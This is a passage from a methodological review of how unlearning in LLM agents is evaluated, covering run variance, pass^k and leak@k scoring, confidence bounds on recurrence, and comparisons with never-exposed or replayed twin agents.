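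*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large such variation can be. It reports averages and standard deviations over three runs on ALFWorld and WebShop. A Qwen model trained with one method succeeded on 86.4% of familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks (standard deviation 1.6 points) and 79.1% of unfamiliar ones (standard deviation 10.6 points). Another model averaged 12.9% on WebShop, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Standard deviations from three runs are rough, but they show that a single measurement can be off by ten points. The 29-point gap for Claude is still nearly three times the largest of these standard deviations.

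*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found less variation in a larger test. With 500 coding tasks and no change to the agent, the lowest and highest of ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. These gaps are still larger than many of the differences between unlearning methods.

### Why more runs can't replace more targets

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test many targets once or a few targets many times. Suppose there are $N$ targets with $R$ runs each. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is then

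$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the true rates differ between targets, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same target. More runs reduce only the second term, while more targets reduce both.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma_b^2=1/12$ and $\mu_w=1/6$. With these values, a budget of 500 runs gives very different precision depending on how the evaluator divides it:

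| Targets | Runs per target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 25 | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 500 | 28.9 points |

The last design measures one target very precisely but reveals almost nothing about the others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used this kind of design to study coding agents, with 52 runs per configuration on a single task. The design is good for measuring how much identical runs differ, but it can't show how well an agent does on other tasks.

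A common mistake is to treat all 500 runs as independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so the extra runs mostly repeated the first result. Treating the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model.

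The effective number of independent runs is

$$\frac{NR}{1+(R-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same target. Shi and Wang's WebShop experiment had 100 targets and five runs of each. If the correlation were the 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues found for the median model, those 500 runs would be worth about 126 independent ones. The correlation for exact match may well be different, since an agent can repeat a purchase without repeating every action.

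Some evaluators care only about the targets already in the test, such as an owner with a fixed list of ten forbidden cabinets. For them, the differences between targets are no longer a source of error. The variance is then $\mu_w/(NR)$, so more runs reduce it, and pooling makes the interval about twice as wide as necessary. A researcher who claims that a method works on household items in general needs more items instead.

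Targets can also be related, for example when they share an unlearning prompt. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which corrects for results that rise and fall together within a group. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. But the correction works poorly when there is little data. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and got reliable intervals only from a Bayesian model that estimates a separate success rate for each group.

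Neither method can help if every result depends on one trained conversion model, because all the results then belong to one group. The evaluator would have to repeat the training. Shi and Wang come closer to this by averaging their ALFWorld results over five random seeds, although their main table doesn't show how much the results varied between seeds.

Repeated runs are still worth having. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a rough estimate of how much of the uncertainty comes from repetition and how much from the choice of problems. They also calculate the most economical number of runs per target:

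$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}},$$

where $c_p$ is the cost of adding a target and $c_g$ the cost of one run. Adding an unlearning target can be expensive, because someone has to generate and test prompts for it. If it costs as much as 20 runs, the best number is about three runs per target with their median variance ratio, and about six with the values in Miller's example.

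Small differences between methods take more runs to detect than large ones. According to a calculation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, detecting a two-point gain with 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each method, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. An evaluator can avoid some of these runs by testing both methods on the same targets and analysing the difference in scores for each target. Hard targets tend to lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation between targets.

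### Choosing prompts and scoring them

An evaluator who tries several unlearning prompts and reports the best score will usually overstate how well that prompt works. Suppose five prompts each work on 80% of targets, and the evaluator tests each on 20 targets. If the results are independent, the best score will average about 90%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this bias comes from selecting and evaluating on the same data, and that it occurs even if nobody trains a model.

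Experiments with other kinds of prompts show how much of an apparent gain can disappear:

- In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, revised prompts gained five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to select them. On 47 new consultations there was no gain.
- *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected a prompt on 24 tasks and then tested it on 500 tasks about other topics. The average score still rose from 0.702 to 0.781, but by less than on the original 24. The new prompt made 147 of the 500 tasks worse.
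- In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the test examples also served as feedback for improving the prompt, and 73.4% when they didn't.

The conversion model raises the same problem, because its training rewards prompts that worked on particular targets. Ye and colleagues don't say whether the final scores include the training targets. If they do, part of the benefit of fine-tuning could come from the model reproducing prompts that had already worked on those targets. In GridWorld, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o mini's efficacy from 0.88 to 0.99, and a test on new cells would show how much of this gain carries over.

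To avoid the problem, an evaluator can divide the targets into three groups before training starts: one to train the conversion model, one to choose $m$ and other settings, and one to compute the final score. Related targets, such as questions from the same category, should stay in the same group if the aim is to predict success on new categories. An owner who only wants the agent to avoid cabinet 6 doesn't need other targets, but should still test the chosen prompt on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

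## Should a forgotten behaviour have to stay away on every run?

An owner choosing between unlearning prompts needs only one that works, but once the agent is back in use, it has to avoid the forgotten behaviour on every run. These requirements need different scores. Unlearning efficacy is an any-run score, so one pass in five attempts appears to be enough to count a target as forgotten. An every-run score counts a target as forgotten only if all $k$ runs pass. The recurrence rate is the share of runs after unlearning in which the behaviour appears.

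### Finding a prompt and relying on it

Any-run scores suit a search for a working prompt, because a failed attempt in a simulator does no harm and the owner can keep the prompt that passed. They can also suit an agent in use, if a filter blocks the forbidden action in time and makes the agent try again. A failed try then only causes a delay, so the owner mainly wants to know whether the agent finds an acceptable way to do the task within a few tries.

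Without such a filter, a robot that opens cabinet 6 in one run out of five has still opened it, so which score is more useful depends on whether repeated openings add to the harm. If the cabinet has a loose door and every opening damages the hinge, the recurrence rate is more useful because it predicts the total damage. But if a single walk to the medication cabinet is enough to reveal the owner's illness, further walks add little harm. An every-run score is then more useful because it estimates how likely the robot is to make no such walk at all.

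When the owner tests an accepted prompt again, five new runs are enough to catch a very poor one. A prompt that keeps the behaviour away in 34% of runs has only a 0.5% chance of passing all five. But a prompt that works in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of passing all five, so it takes many more runs to tell a fairly good prompt from a reliable one.

### Measuring reliability over several runs

The every-run score comes from research on what agents can do. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it as pass^k, written with a caret to distinguish it from pass@k. Their agents talk to a simulated customer, follow a company's rules and use tools to change its database. A run passes if the database ends up in the right state. If $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task pass, the estimate for that task is

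$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run passed. The final score is the average over all tasks.

For unlearning, a run passes if the forgotten behaviour doesn't appear. Suppose the agent avoids cabinet 6 in eight of ten runs. Of the 252 sets of five runs, 56 contain only passing runs, so the every-run score is 0.22. The any-run score is 1, because every set of five contains at least three passing runs. Raising the observed pass rate to the fifth power would instead give an every-run score of $0.8^5\approx 0.33$. That estimate is too high on average, because $p^5$ becomes steeper as the pass rate $p$ rises.

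GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance that it completes a task on eight runs in a row, was below 25%. The model is old, but an agent's pass^8 can still be far below its average success rate. An agent with an average success rate of 50% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.4% to 50%. It would score 0.4% if it had a 50% chance of completing each task on each run, and 50% if it always completed the same half of the tasks and always failed the rest.

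Work from 2026 continues to use the measure. *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents to call tools, applies it to τ-bench and an extension with more varied customers. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides the every-run score for three runs by the average success rate:

$$\rho^3=\frac{\text{pass}^3}{\text{pass}@1}.$$

A value of 1 means that the agent always completes the tasks it can complete at all. For unlearning, this ratio could mislead on its own, because an agent that forgets only one target in ten would still get a 1 if it forgot that target on every run. An evaluator who reports the ratio should also report the two scores behind it.

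### How a small recurrence rate adds up

If runs are independent and the behaviour appears in each with probability $q$, the chance of $k$ clean runs is $(1-q)^k$. When $q$ is 2%, the chance is 90% for five runs, 36% for fifty and 13% for a hundred. The behaviour then returns once in 50 runs on average, or about every five days for a robot that does ten such tasks a day.

Ye and colleagues found rates of this size in GridWorld, in a test where an observer tries to work out what the agent has forgotten. They chose ten pairs of start and end points near the forgotten cell and ran the agent ten times on each pair. The best route led through the cell, and before unlearning the agents entered it in 93% to 99% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. After unlearning, the agents still entered it in 1% to 2% of runs with natural-language prompts, 5% to 8% with code and 18% to 24%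 with examples.

An average rate doesn't reveal whether every target recurs occasionally or a few recur all the time. In the table below, the average recurrence rate is 2% in every column, but the share of targets that stay away in every run differs greatly:

| Number of runs | Every target recurs in 2% of runs | One target in ten recurs in 20% of runs | One target in fifty recurs in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
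| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% | 98% |

The every-run score falls fastest when all targets recur at the same rate, so 13% is the lowest score to expect from a hundred independent runs with an average recurrence rate of 2%. The right response also differs between the columns. If one target in fifty always recurs, the owner can find it quickly and write a better prompt for it. If every target recurs in 2% of runs, no single target stands out, and the owner may have to change the method or add a filter.

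In GridWorld with example-based prompts, the failures look more like they come from a few cells that the model persistently fails to forget. GPT-4o mini entered the cell it was meant to forget in 24% of runs, and it had still not forgotten 24% of cells after five attempts. This comparison is rough, because the two figures probably come from different tasks.

A recurrence rate also depends on how long the runs are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for reliability tests partly because its long conversations show how errors accumulate from turn to turn. The chance that a forgotten behaviour returns can also build up over a run. If the behaviour has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step, it will appear in about 2% of runs with 20 steps and 18% of runs with 200. A rate measured on short test tasks could therefore be much too low for an agent that works for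 hours.

Scoring errors also accumulate. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly reports the behaviour in 1% of clean runs. An agent that never shows the behaviour would have only a 37% chance of passing a hundred runs without a false alarm. Before using a strict every-run score, the evaluator should read the logs of the failed runs to check that the behaviour occurred. Missed recurrences are harder to catch, because the evaluator would have to check a sample of the runs that passed.

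### What a clean record proves

If the behaviour doesn't appear in any of $n$ runs, the recurrence rate may still be well above zero. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
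| 299 | 1% |

For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to $3/n$, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no recurrence.

A more general formula also covers records with some recurrences. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use it to test unlearned chat models. With $S$ recurrences in $n$ runs and an error rate of $\alpha$, the upper bound is

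$$B(1-\alpha;\,S+1,\,n-S),$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution. Two recurrences in 100 runs, for example, give a 95% upper bound of 6.2%. If the 100 GridWorld runs were independent, the 2% recurrence rate of GPT-4o mini with natural-language prompts could really be as high as that. In the same kind of test, the agent never followed a forgotten route, so the upper bound there is 3%.

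Shi and Wang used five runs per target, which provides very little information about any single target. An agent that repeated a forgotten sequence in 45% of runs would still have a 5% chance of not repeating it in any of the five. Five runs per target can provide much more information about the average over many targets, as long as the evaluator also reports how the recurrences were distributed.

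GiRPO's agent still repeated an average of nine of the 595 completed cleaning trajectories per round of runs, or 45 repeats over five rounds. These could all come from the same nine tasks or from 45 different ones, so the every-run score for five runs lies between 92.4% and 98.5%. After 50 rounds, the agent would have repeated the forgotten sequence on only nine tasks if the same nine account for every repeat, but on about 317 if all 595 share the average repeat rate of 1.5%. Publishing the number of repeats for each task would help to tell these cases apart.

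None of the 55 failed trajectories recurred in five runs each. The upper bound on the recurrence rate of any individual trajectory is still 45%. For the average rate over these 55 trajectories, the evaluator can use all 275 runs, which lowers the bound to 1.1% if the runs are independent. A claim about failed trajectories in general is less certain, because recurrences might be concentrated in a few trajectories that the test did not include. The evaluator must then calculate the bound from 55 trajectories instead of 275 runs, which raises it to 5.3%.

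### From one greedy answer to many samples

Research on chat models has already moved from testing one output to testing many. Most unlearning tests for these models use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each question gets a single answer. A supposedly forgotten fact can be the second most likely answer to every question without showing up in the test. Users usually get sampled answers, however, so they could still see it.

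Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per question and counted a leak whenever an answer contained the relevant keyword. The model seemed to have forgotten the books when judged by its greedy answers. With sampling, the 99% upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A bound that high takes about 80 actual leaks in 1,024 answers, so it doesn't just reflect uncertainty. Some of these leaks could be guesses, and the comparison doesn't include a model that never saw the books.

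On TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors, Scholten and colleagues found that the average score of sampled answers matched the greedy score for two gradient-based unlearning methods. But individual answers varied considerably, and two models with the same greedy score could have very different chances of revealing a lot. Someone who can ask the same question many times will eventually get one of the more revealing answers.

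Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what such a person could learn. Their score is the expected value of the most revealing of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right],$$

where $S_j$ is a number from 0 to 1 that rates how much answer $j$ reveals. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers. The estimator is then the same as for pass@k, with leaks in place of correct programs, and $1-\text{leak@}k$ is the every-run score for keeping the secret.

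They sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated the score for up to 128. On TOFU, the models had to forget 20 of the 200 authors, and a separate language model judged whether an answer implied the correct one. These are the results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1:

| Model | Leak in one answer | Leak in 128 answers | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
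| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% | 0.369 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 76.4% | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | 0.350 |
| PMC | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.397 |
| Never saw the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0.382 |

A leak rate that rises with the number of answers is weak evidence that unlearning failed. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from a sharp rise that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, but the rate also rises from 16.9% to 62.2% for the model that never saw the 20 authors. That model has nothing to forget, so its "leaks" must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge. NPO's leak rate in 128 answers is 12 points higher than that model's, which does suggest incomplete forgetting. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, has a lower leak rate than the never-exposed model at every number of answers.

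Even so, an average can hide leaks on particular questions. When asked which field one author's books focus on, the model that never saw the author answered "psychology" even in the most revealing of 128 answers. BLUR-NPO's most revealing answer was "leadership", which is correct. In a test on news articles, however, a model that had never seen the articles was asked which number would replace Polish bus route 666, and the most revealing of its 64 answers was 669, the right number. A leak on one question is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a model that never saw the material gives the same answer.

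RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds those that leak to the material to be forgotten. Its leak rate of 4.1% is impressive, but the training and the final score seem to use the same questions about the 20 authors. A stronger test would ask about the same facts in new ways. RULE helped much less on the news articles, where its score for 128 answers was still 0.68, compared with 0.97 for the original model and 0.79 for BLUR-NPO.

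A model that has lost the ability to answer at all can also get a perfect leak score. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model unlearned with NPO on questions about hazardous biology, and its accuracy stayed at 26% however many answers they sampled, about what guessing among four options would give. When they let it write freely, it produced gibberish, so its leak score was 0.

### A dispute about what to measure

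Reisizadeh and colleagues criticise the earlier work for averaging leaks over single answers and not measuring how the risk grows when someone keeps asking. This objection is too strong for leaks that either happen or don't, because a bound for one answer can be used to calculate the bound for many. If the leak rate for a question is at most $q$, the chance of a leak in $k$ independent answers is at most $1-(1-q)^k$. A question with a leak rate of 10% has a 65% chance of leaking at least once in ten such answers.

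Their objection to the word-overlap score that Scholten and colleagues used on TOFU is more convincing. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences, so the problem from the Kuwait City example applies too.

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Scholten and colleagues use an entropy penalty to train the model to give less varied answers to the forgotten questions, and they switch to greedy decoding when the model is confident. This reduced the risk of leaks in their tests. But in the table above, NPO leaked slightly more with the entropy penalty than without it. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the penalty on a different model with a different measure and don't mention the switch to greedy decoding, so their result doesn't refute the full method. Reducing variety can also make leaks more likely if the one answer that remains is the secret.

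### Sampling an agent's runs

Both studies test text answers, not agents, but their main lesson should carry over because an agent's actions also come from a probability distribution. Suppose that, after unlearning, the household agent has a 60% chance of checking a drawer first and a 40% chance of starting its old route. It would never start the old route if it always took the most likely action, but with ordinary sampling it would do so in 40% of runs.

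For exact match, greedy testing, where the agent always takes its most likely action, can be stricter than sampling. An agent may repeat a six-step sequence in only a third of sampled runs even though the recorded action is the most likely one at every step. With greedy choices and an unchanging environment, it would repeat the whole sequence every time. A low exact match under sampling can therefore hide that the recorded actions are still the most likely ones. Running both tests would reveal this, although real systems can vary somewhat even at temperature 0.

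The evaluator should also use the same sampling settings as the deployed agent, including top-p as well as temperature. Top-p restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that sampling more answers hardly increased leaks when $p$ was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but did increase them when $p$ was 1, even at temperature 0.2. This is because a top-p of 0.2 leaves only one choice if the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%, which makes sampling the same as greedy decoding.

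The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle for agents than for chat models. Sampling 200 runs for each of the 595 completed cleaning trajectories would take 119,000 runs, each with many calls to the model. An evaluator could instead run every target a few times and save the long tests for targets where a single recurrence would do serious harm. Targets that recur in the short test should also get more runs. As with selected prompts, their recurrence rates should be estimated from the new runs only.

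## Does the agent behave like one that never learned the behaviour?

A robot that has unlearned opening cabinet 6 can still reveal what its owner wanted it to forget. If it is looking for a mug that is in cabinet 6, and it searches every other cabinet and then gives up, anyone watching can guess which cabinet is special. This defeats the purpose of unlearning if the owner wants privacy, but not if the owner only wants the robot to avoid a loose door.

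Ye and colleagues tested their method against an observer of this kind, who can give the agent tasks and watch what it does but doesn't know what it has forgotten. The observer checks a suspected place by choosing tasks whose best solution passes through it. If the agent keeps taking a longer route, the observer concludes that someone made it forget the place. Ye and colleagues argue that the observer can't tell forgetting from never having learned if an agent that was never exposed to the place would take the same detours.

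A never-exposed agent is therefore a better standard for privacy than an avoidance rate, but the two standards can conflict. Ye and colleagues' formula sets the probability of entering a forgotten state to zero. A robot new to the house would open cabinet 6 as readily as any other cabinet, so an unlearned robot can't both act like a new one and never open cabinet 6.

### What the divergence measures

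To make this standard measurable, Ye and colleagues limit how far the agent's choices under the altered prompt $f(x)$ may differ from those of the never-exposed agent:

$$d\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s;f(x))\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(a\mid s)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance and $d$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Their example of such a measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

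$$d_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

which is the average evidence that one observation provides for $P$ over $Q$ when $P$ is the true source. Suppose a newcomer walks straight through a cell in 90% of runs and around it in 10%, while the unlearned agent always walks around it. Each detour is then ten times as likely to come from the unlearned agent, and three detours in a row favour it by 1,000 to 1. The divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 per run.

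The order of the two agents in the formula matters. If a newcomer enters the cell in 2% of runs and the unlearned agent never does, the divergence is just 0.02. But it is infinite if the unlearned agent ever does something the newcomer never would. Ye and colleagues don't set a value for $\epsilon$ or report a measured divergence, so they support the definition only with a theorem and the observer tests.

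### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns whole runs. Write $P_{un}$ and $P_{ref}$ for the probabilities of each possible run by the unlearned and the never-exposed agent. Ye and colleagues state that

$$d_{KL}(P_{un}\,\|\,P_{ref})\le L\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r^*(x,y)-r(x,y)\big].$$

$L$ limits how much the agent's behaviour can change when its prompts change. $\Delta$ is the average gap between the ideal score $r^*$ of an unlearning prompt $y$ and the score $r$ that the conversion model has learned to give it. Ye and colleagues argue that training shrinks this gap to zero, which would make the two agents indistinguishable.

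The proof assumes that a perfect conversion model would write prompts that make the agent act like the never-exposed agent, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to establish. But training favours prompts that meet the unlearning objective, whether or not they make the agent act that way. Even with a perfectly trained conversion model, the agent could still take conspicuous detours.

The proof also assumes that $L$ is finite, which Ye and colleagues describe as a common assumption for transformers, but they give no value for it. Adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse what an agent does, so $L$ could be too large for the bound to be very informative.

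Two steps of the printed proof are also flawed. First, the divergence over a run is a sum over its steps, so the bound should grow with the length of the run, but the final formula doesn't include that length. Second, an average gap of zero doesn't mean the scores are right. Suppose the conversion model writes two prompts equally often, and its score is 1 too high for one and 1 too low for the other. The errors cancel, so $\Delta$ is 0 and, by the theorem, the conversion model should already be ideal. But with $\beta=1$, the ideal model would write the underrated prompt 88% of the time. A valid bound would need the error to be small for every prompt. The theorem doesn't show that the two agents behave alike, so the evidence has to come from observing their behaviour.

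### The observer test in GridWorld

Ye and colleagues gave the same ten pairs of start and end points, with ten runs each, to the agent before unlearning, the same agent after unlearning, and a never-exposed agent, which they built by leaving the target out of every prompt during training and execution. For a whole grid, the observer instead tried to reconstruct the layout from the agent's movements. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

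| Measure | Prompts | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the forgotten cell | Natural language | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | Code | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | Examples | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Follows the forgotten route | Natural language | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| | Code | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| | Examples | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Share of the grid reconstructed | Natural language | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
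| | Code | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | Examples | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The unlearned agent is close to the never-exposed one on all three measures with natural-language prompts, but easy to tell apart from it with examples. If the unlearned agent truly entered the cell in 24% of runs and the never-exposed agent in 1%, an observer who only counted visits would need five or six runs, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the agent had unlearned something. If the unlearned agent's rate were 2% instead, the observer would need about 765 runs.

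But two visits in 100 runs and one in 100 are too few to show whether the rates differ. The 95% interval is about 0.6% to 7% for the unlearned agent and 0.2% to 5.4% for the never-exposed one. The unlearned agent could plausibly enter the cell up to six percentage points more often than the never-exposed agent. These intervals are too narrow if runs with the same start and end points tend to have the same result. If the correlation between such runs were 0.5, the 100 runs would give only as much information as about 18 independent runs.

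Across the three language models, the unlearned agents entered the cell in 5 of 300 runs with natural-language prompts, and the never-exposed agents in 4. With code the counts were 19 and 5, and with examples 61 and 4. The test therefore separates weak methods from strong ones, but it can't prove that the best method produces a perfect match. To show that the match is close enough, the evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then show that the real one is smaller. If both agents enter the cell in 1.5% of independent runs, about 100 runs of each are usually enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points, but ruling out a difference of one point takes about 2,500 of each.

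A more basic problem is that the never-exposed agent hardly ever enters the cell, although the best route leads through it. An ordinary newcomer who could see the whole grid would surely walk through an open cell, but this agent probably avoids it because its prompts don't mention it. Both agents therefore take detours, and an observer who knows that the cell is open will notice those detours. The close match shows only that the observer can't tell whether the owner removed the cell from the agent's knowledge or never included it. An owner who wants to hide that cabinet 6 is special needs to compare the agent with one that gets the full list of cabinets but has no memory of earlier runs.

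The reconstruction scores are harder to interpret. For Claude 3 Haiku with natural-language prompts, the observer recovered less of the grid from the unlearned agent (0.12) than from the never-exposed one (0.16), and for Llama slightly more (0.15 and 0.13). Ye and colleagues don't report how many grids they tested, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It is also unclear what the score counts, because an observer guessing at random among three kinds of cell would get about a third of them right, twice the 15% recovered from the never-exposed agent.

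### When forgetting meant doing worse

The reconstruction test comes from research on agents that are controlled by small neural networks rather than a language model and learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods intended to make such agents forget whole environments. One fine-tunes the agent to expect as little reward as possible in the environment it should forget. The other trains the agent in an altered version of that environment, for example one with fake obstacles added.

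To check the result, they used a method they call environment inference. A genetic algorithm starts with random guesses about how the environment responds to each action, keeps those that best explain the agent's behaviour, and combines and mutates them into new ones. In a five-by-five grid, it recovered about 50% of the layout before unlearning and 20% after. They report no figure for an agent that was never exposed to the environment, so the drop doesn't show whether the unlearned agent's behaviour reveals as little about the layout as that agent's would.

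In 2023, Ye and colleagues considered using the never-exposed agent as a standard and rejected it. They retrained an agent without the target grid, and it still did about as well there as the original agent, because it had learned general rules in the other grids, such as avoiding obstacles. By their definition, forgetting means doing worse, so this agent had failed to forget. A more natural conclusion is that the original agent owed little of its skill in that grid to training there. Their own unlearned agent needed 55.8 steps instead of 19.3, and an agent with the same general training that was new to the grid would not need that many. An observer who knew how well such agents perform in new grids could therefore identify the forgotten grid by how badly the unlearned agent did there.

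Doing worse than a newcomer can also be dangerous. In a simulated aircraft landing, collisions with obstacles tripled after unlearning, and Ye and colleagues warn against using such methods carelessly where safety matters. In another test, a film recommender had to forget one user, and its accuracy for that user fell from 92% to 69% or 64%, depending on the method. Ye and colleagues take this as successful forgetting. But they don't report accuracy for a user new to the system, so it is unclear whether the recommender returned to a newcomer's level or fell below it.

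The 2023 paper does include one comparison with a retrained agent. Ye and colleagues calculated the ratio of the probability of wrong actions to that of the correct action at each step, then tested statistically whether the distribution of this ratio differed between the unlearned and retrained agents. They treated a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting. But a high p-value can also result from too little data, and it is never proof that two agents are the same.

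By 2026, they had changed their definition of success to matching an agent never exposed to what was being unlearned, but their test for forgetting a whole grid still required only that the agent take more steps than it had before unlearning.

### Replaying a session without the target

If the target entered the agent's context during a session, there is an exact way to build a never-exposed agent, which is to run the session again without it. Yao and colleagues base their definition of forgetting on such a twin run. They call the problem execution-state unlearning, after the running state that has to change. Let $R_t$ be this state after step $t$, $o_t$ the new input at that step, and $F$ the rule by which the model and its software update the state:

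$$R_t=F(R_{t-1},o_t;\theta).$$

The target $z$ first appears in the input at step $\tau$. The twin gets the same inputs except that $z$ is missing, and its states are $R_t^{-z}$. An unlearning method $U$ is exact if it turns the real final state into the twin's:

$$U(R_T,z)=R_T^{-z}.$$

If the agent samples its actions, the requirement is that the two distributions of future behaviour differ by at most $\epsilon$.

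The two runs are identical up to step $\tau-1$, so the agent can keep everything it computed before the target appeared. Any later state might depend on the target, even if it doesn't mention the target. Yao and colleagues therefore restore the last clean state and replay the remaining inputs without the target, which takes $T-\tau+1$ steps. They prove that this reproduces the twin exactly under three conditions: the randomness is fixed, the later inputs are the ones the twin would have received, and the agent has taken no irreversible action since the clean state.

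They tested this on 280 episodes from three sets of agent tasks, mainly with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The provider test with the revoked preference was a separate experiment. In the table, a leak means that the target appears in the agent's answer, its tool calls or what it writes to memory, and the distance compares the agent's tool calls with the twin's:

| Method | Episodes with a leak | Distance from twin | Avoids the provider |
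|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 86–100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Remove the original source only | 39–94% | 0.33 | 80% |
| Delete the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0.22 | not reported |
| Remove the target's wording everywhere | 0% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Replay without the target | 0% | 0.00 | 32% |
| Full restart without the target (the twin) | 0% | 0.00 | 32% |

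Two methods would have looked like progress on a leak test alone, even though both moved the agent further from its twin. Removing the target's wording everywhere stopped all the leaks, but it left the agent slightly further from its twin than doing nothing, and the agent still acted on the revoked preference every time. In a smaller test, Yao and colleagues cut only the target's tokens out of the model's cached computations. Leaks became less frequent, but the distance from the twin rose from 0.38 to 0.47 because the cut damaged a state that the model had built with those tokens in place.

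The last column shows why an evaluator has to measure the twin's behaviour rather than assume it. The twin avoided the provider 32% of the time, although one might expect 50% when two providers are nearly equivalent. An agent that never avoided the provider would look perfectly cured but would differ from the twin. Measuring the twin also exposed a faulty scoring method. Yao and colleagues dropped an LLM judge because it reported leaks in 34% of cases for the twin, which had nothing to leak.

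When the replayed agent and the twin used the same random seeds, their outputs matched token for token in all 450 samples. Removing the target's wording produced a match in only 1% of samples. The proof predicts a perfect match for the replayed agent, so its result mostly confirms that the software works. With different seeds, the replayed agent differed from the twin no more than two samples from the twin differed from each other, on any of four measures. Yao and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, although the same test did find a difference between the twin and the agent with the removed wording.

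Replaying also required recomputing fewer tokens than restarting, an average of 133 instead of 1,235. But the twin is unrealistic if its inputs are. For example, if the agent mentions the target and the user replies to that, the replay keeps the reply, even though the user would have written something else without the target.

In BEMULA, Xie and colleagues use a control that lacks only the request to forget. The control shows what the agent knew before the request, and the twin shows how the agent should behave after unlearning. An evaluator needs both, because an agent that never stored the information will also match its twin.

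### When nobody can build the comparison agent

This comparison is harder when the behaviour is stored in the weights, because building the never-exposed agent requires retraining without the target. In the grids from 2023, retraining took 199 seconds, compared with 19 for unlearning. Lin and colleagues call retraining a large language model prohibitively costly.

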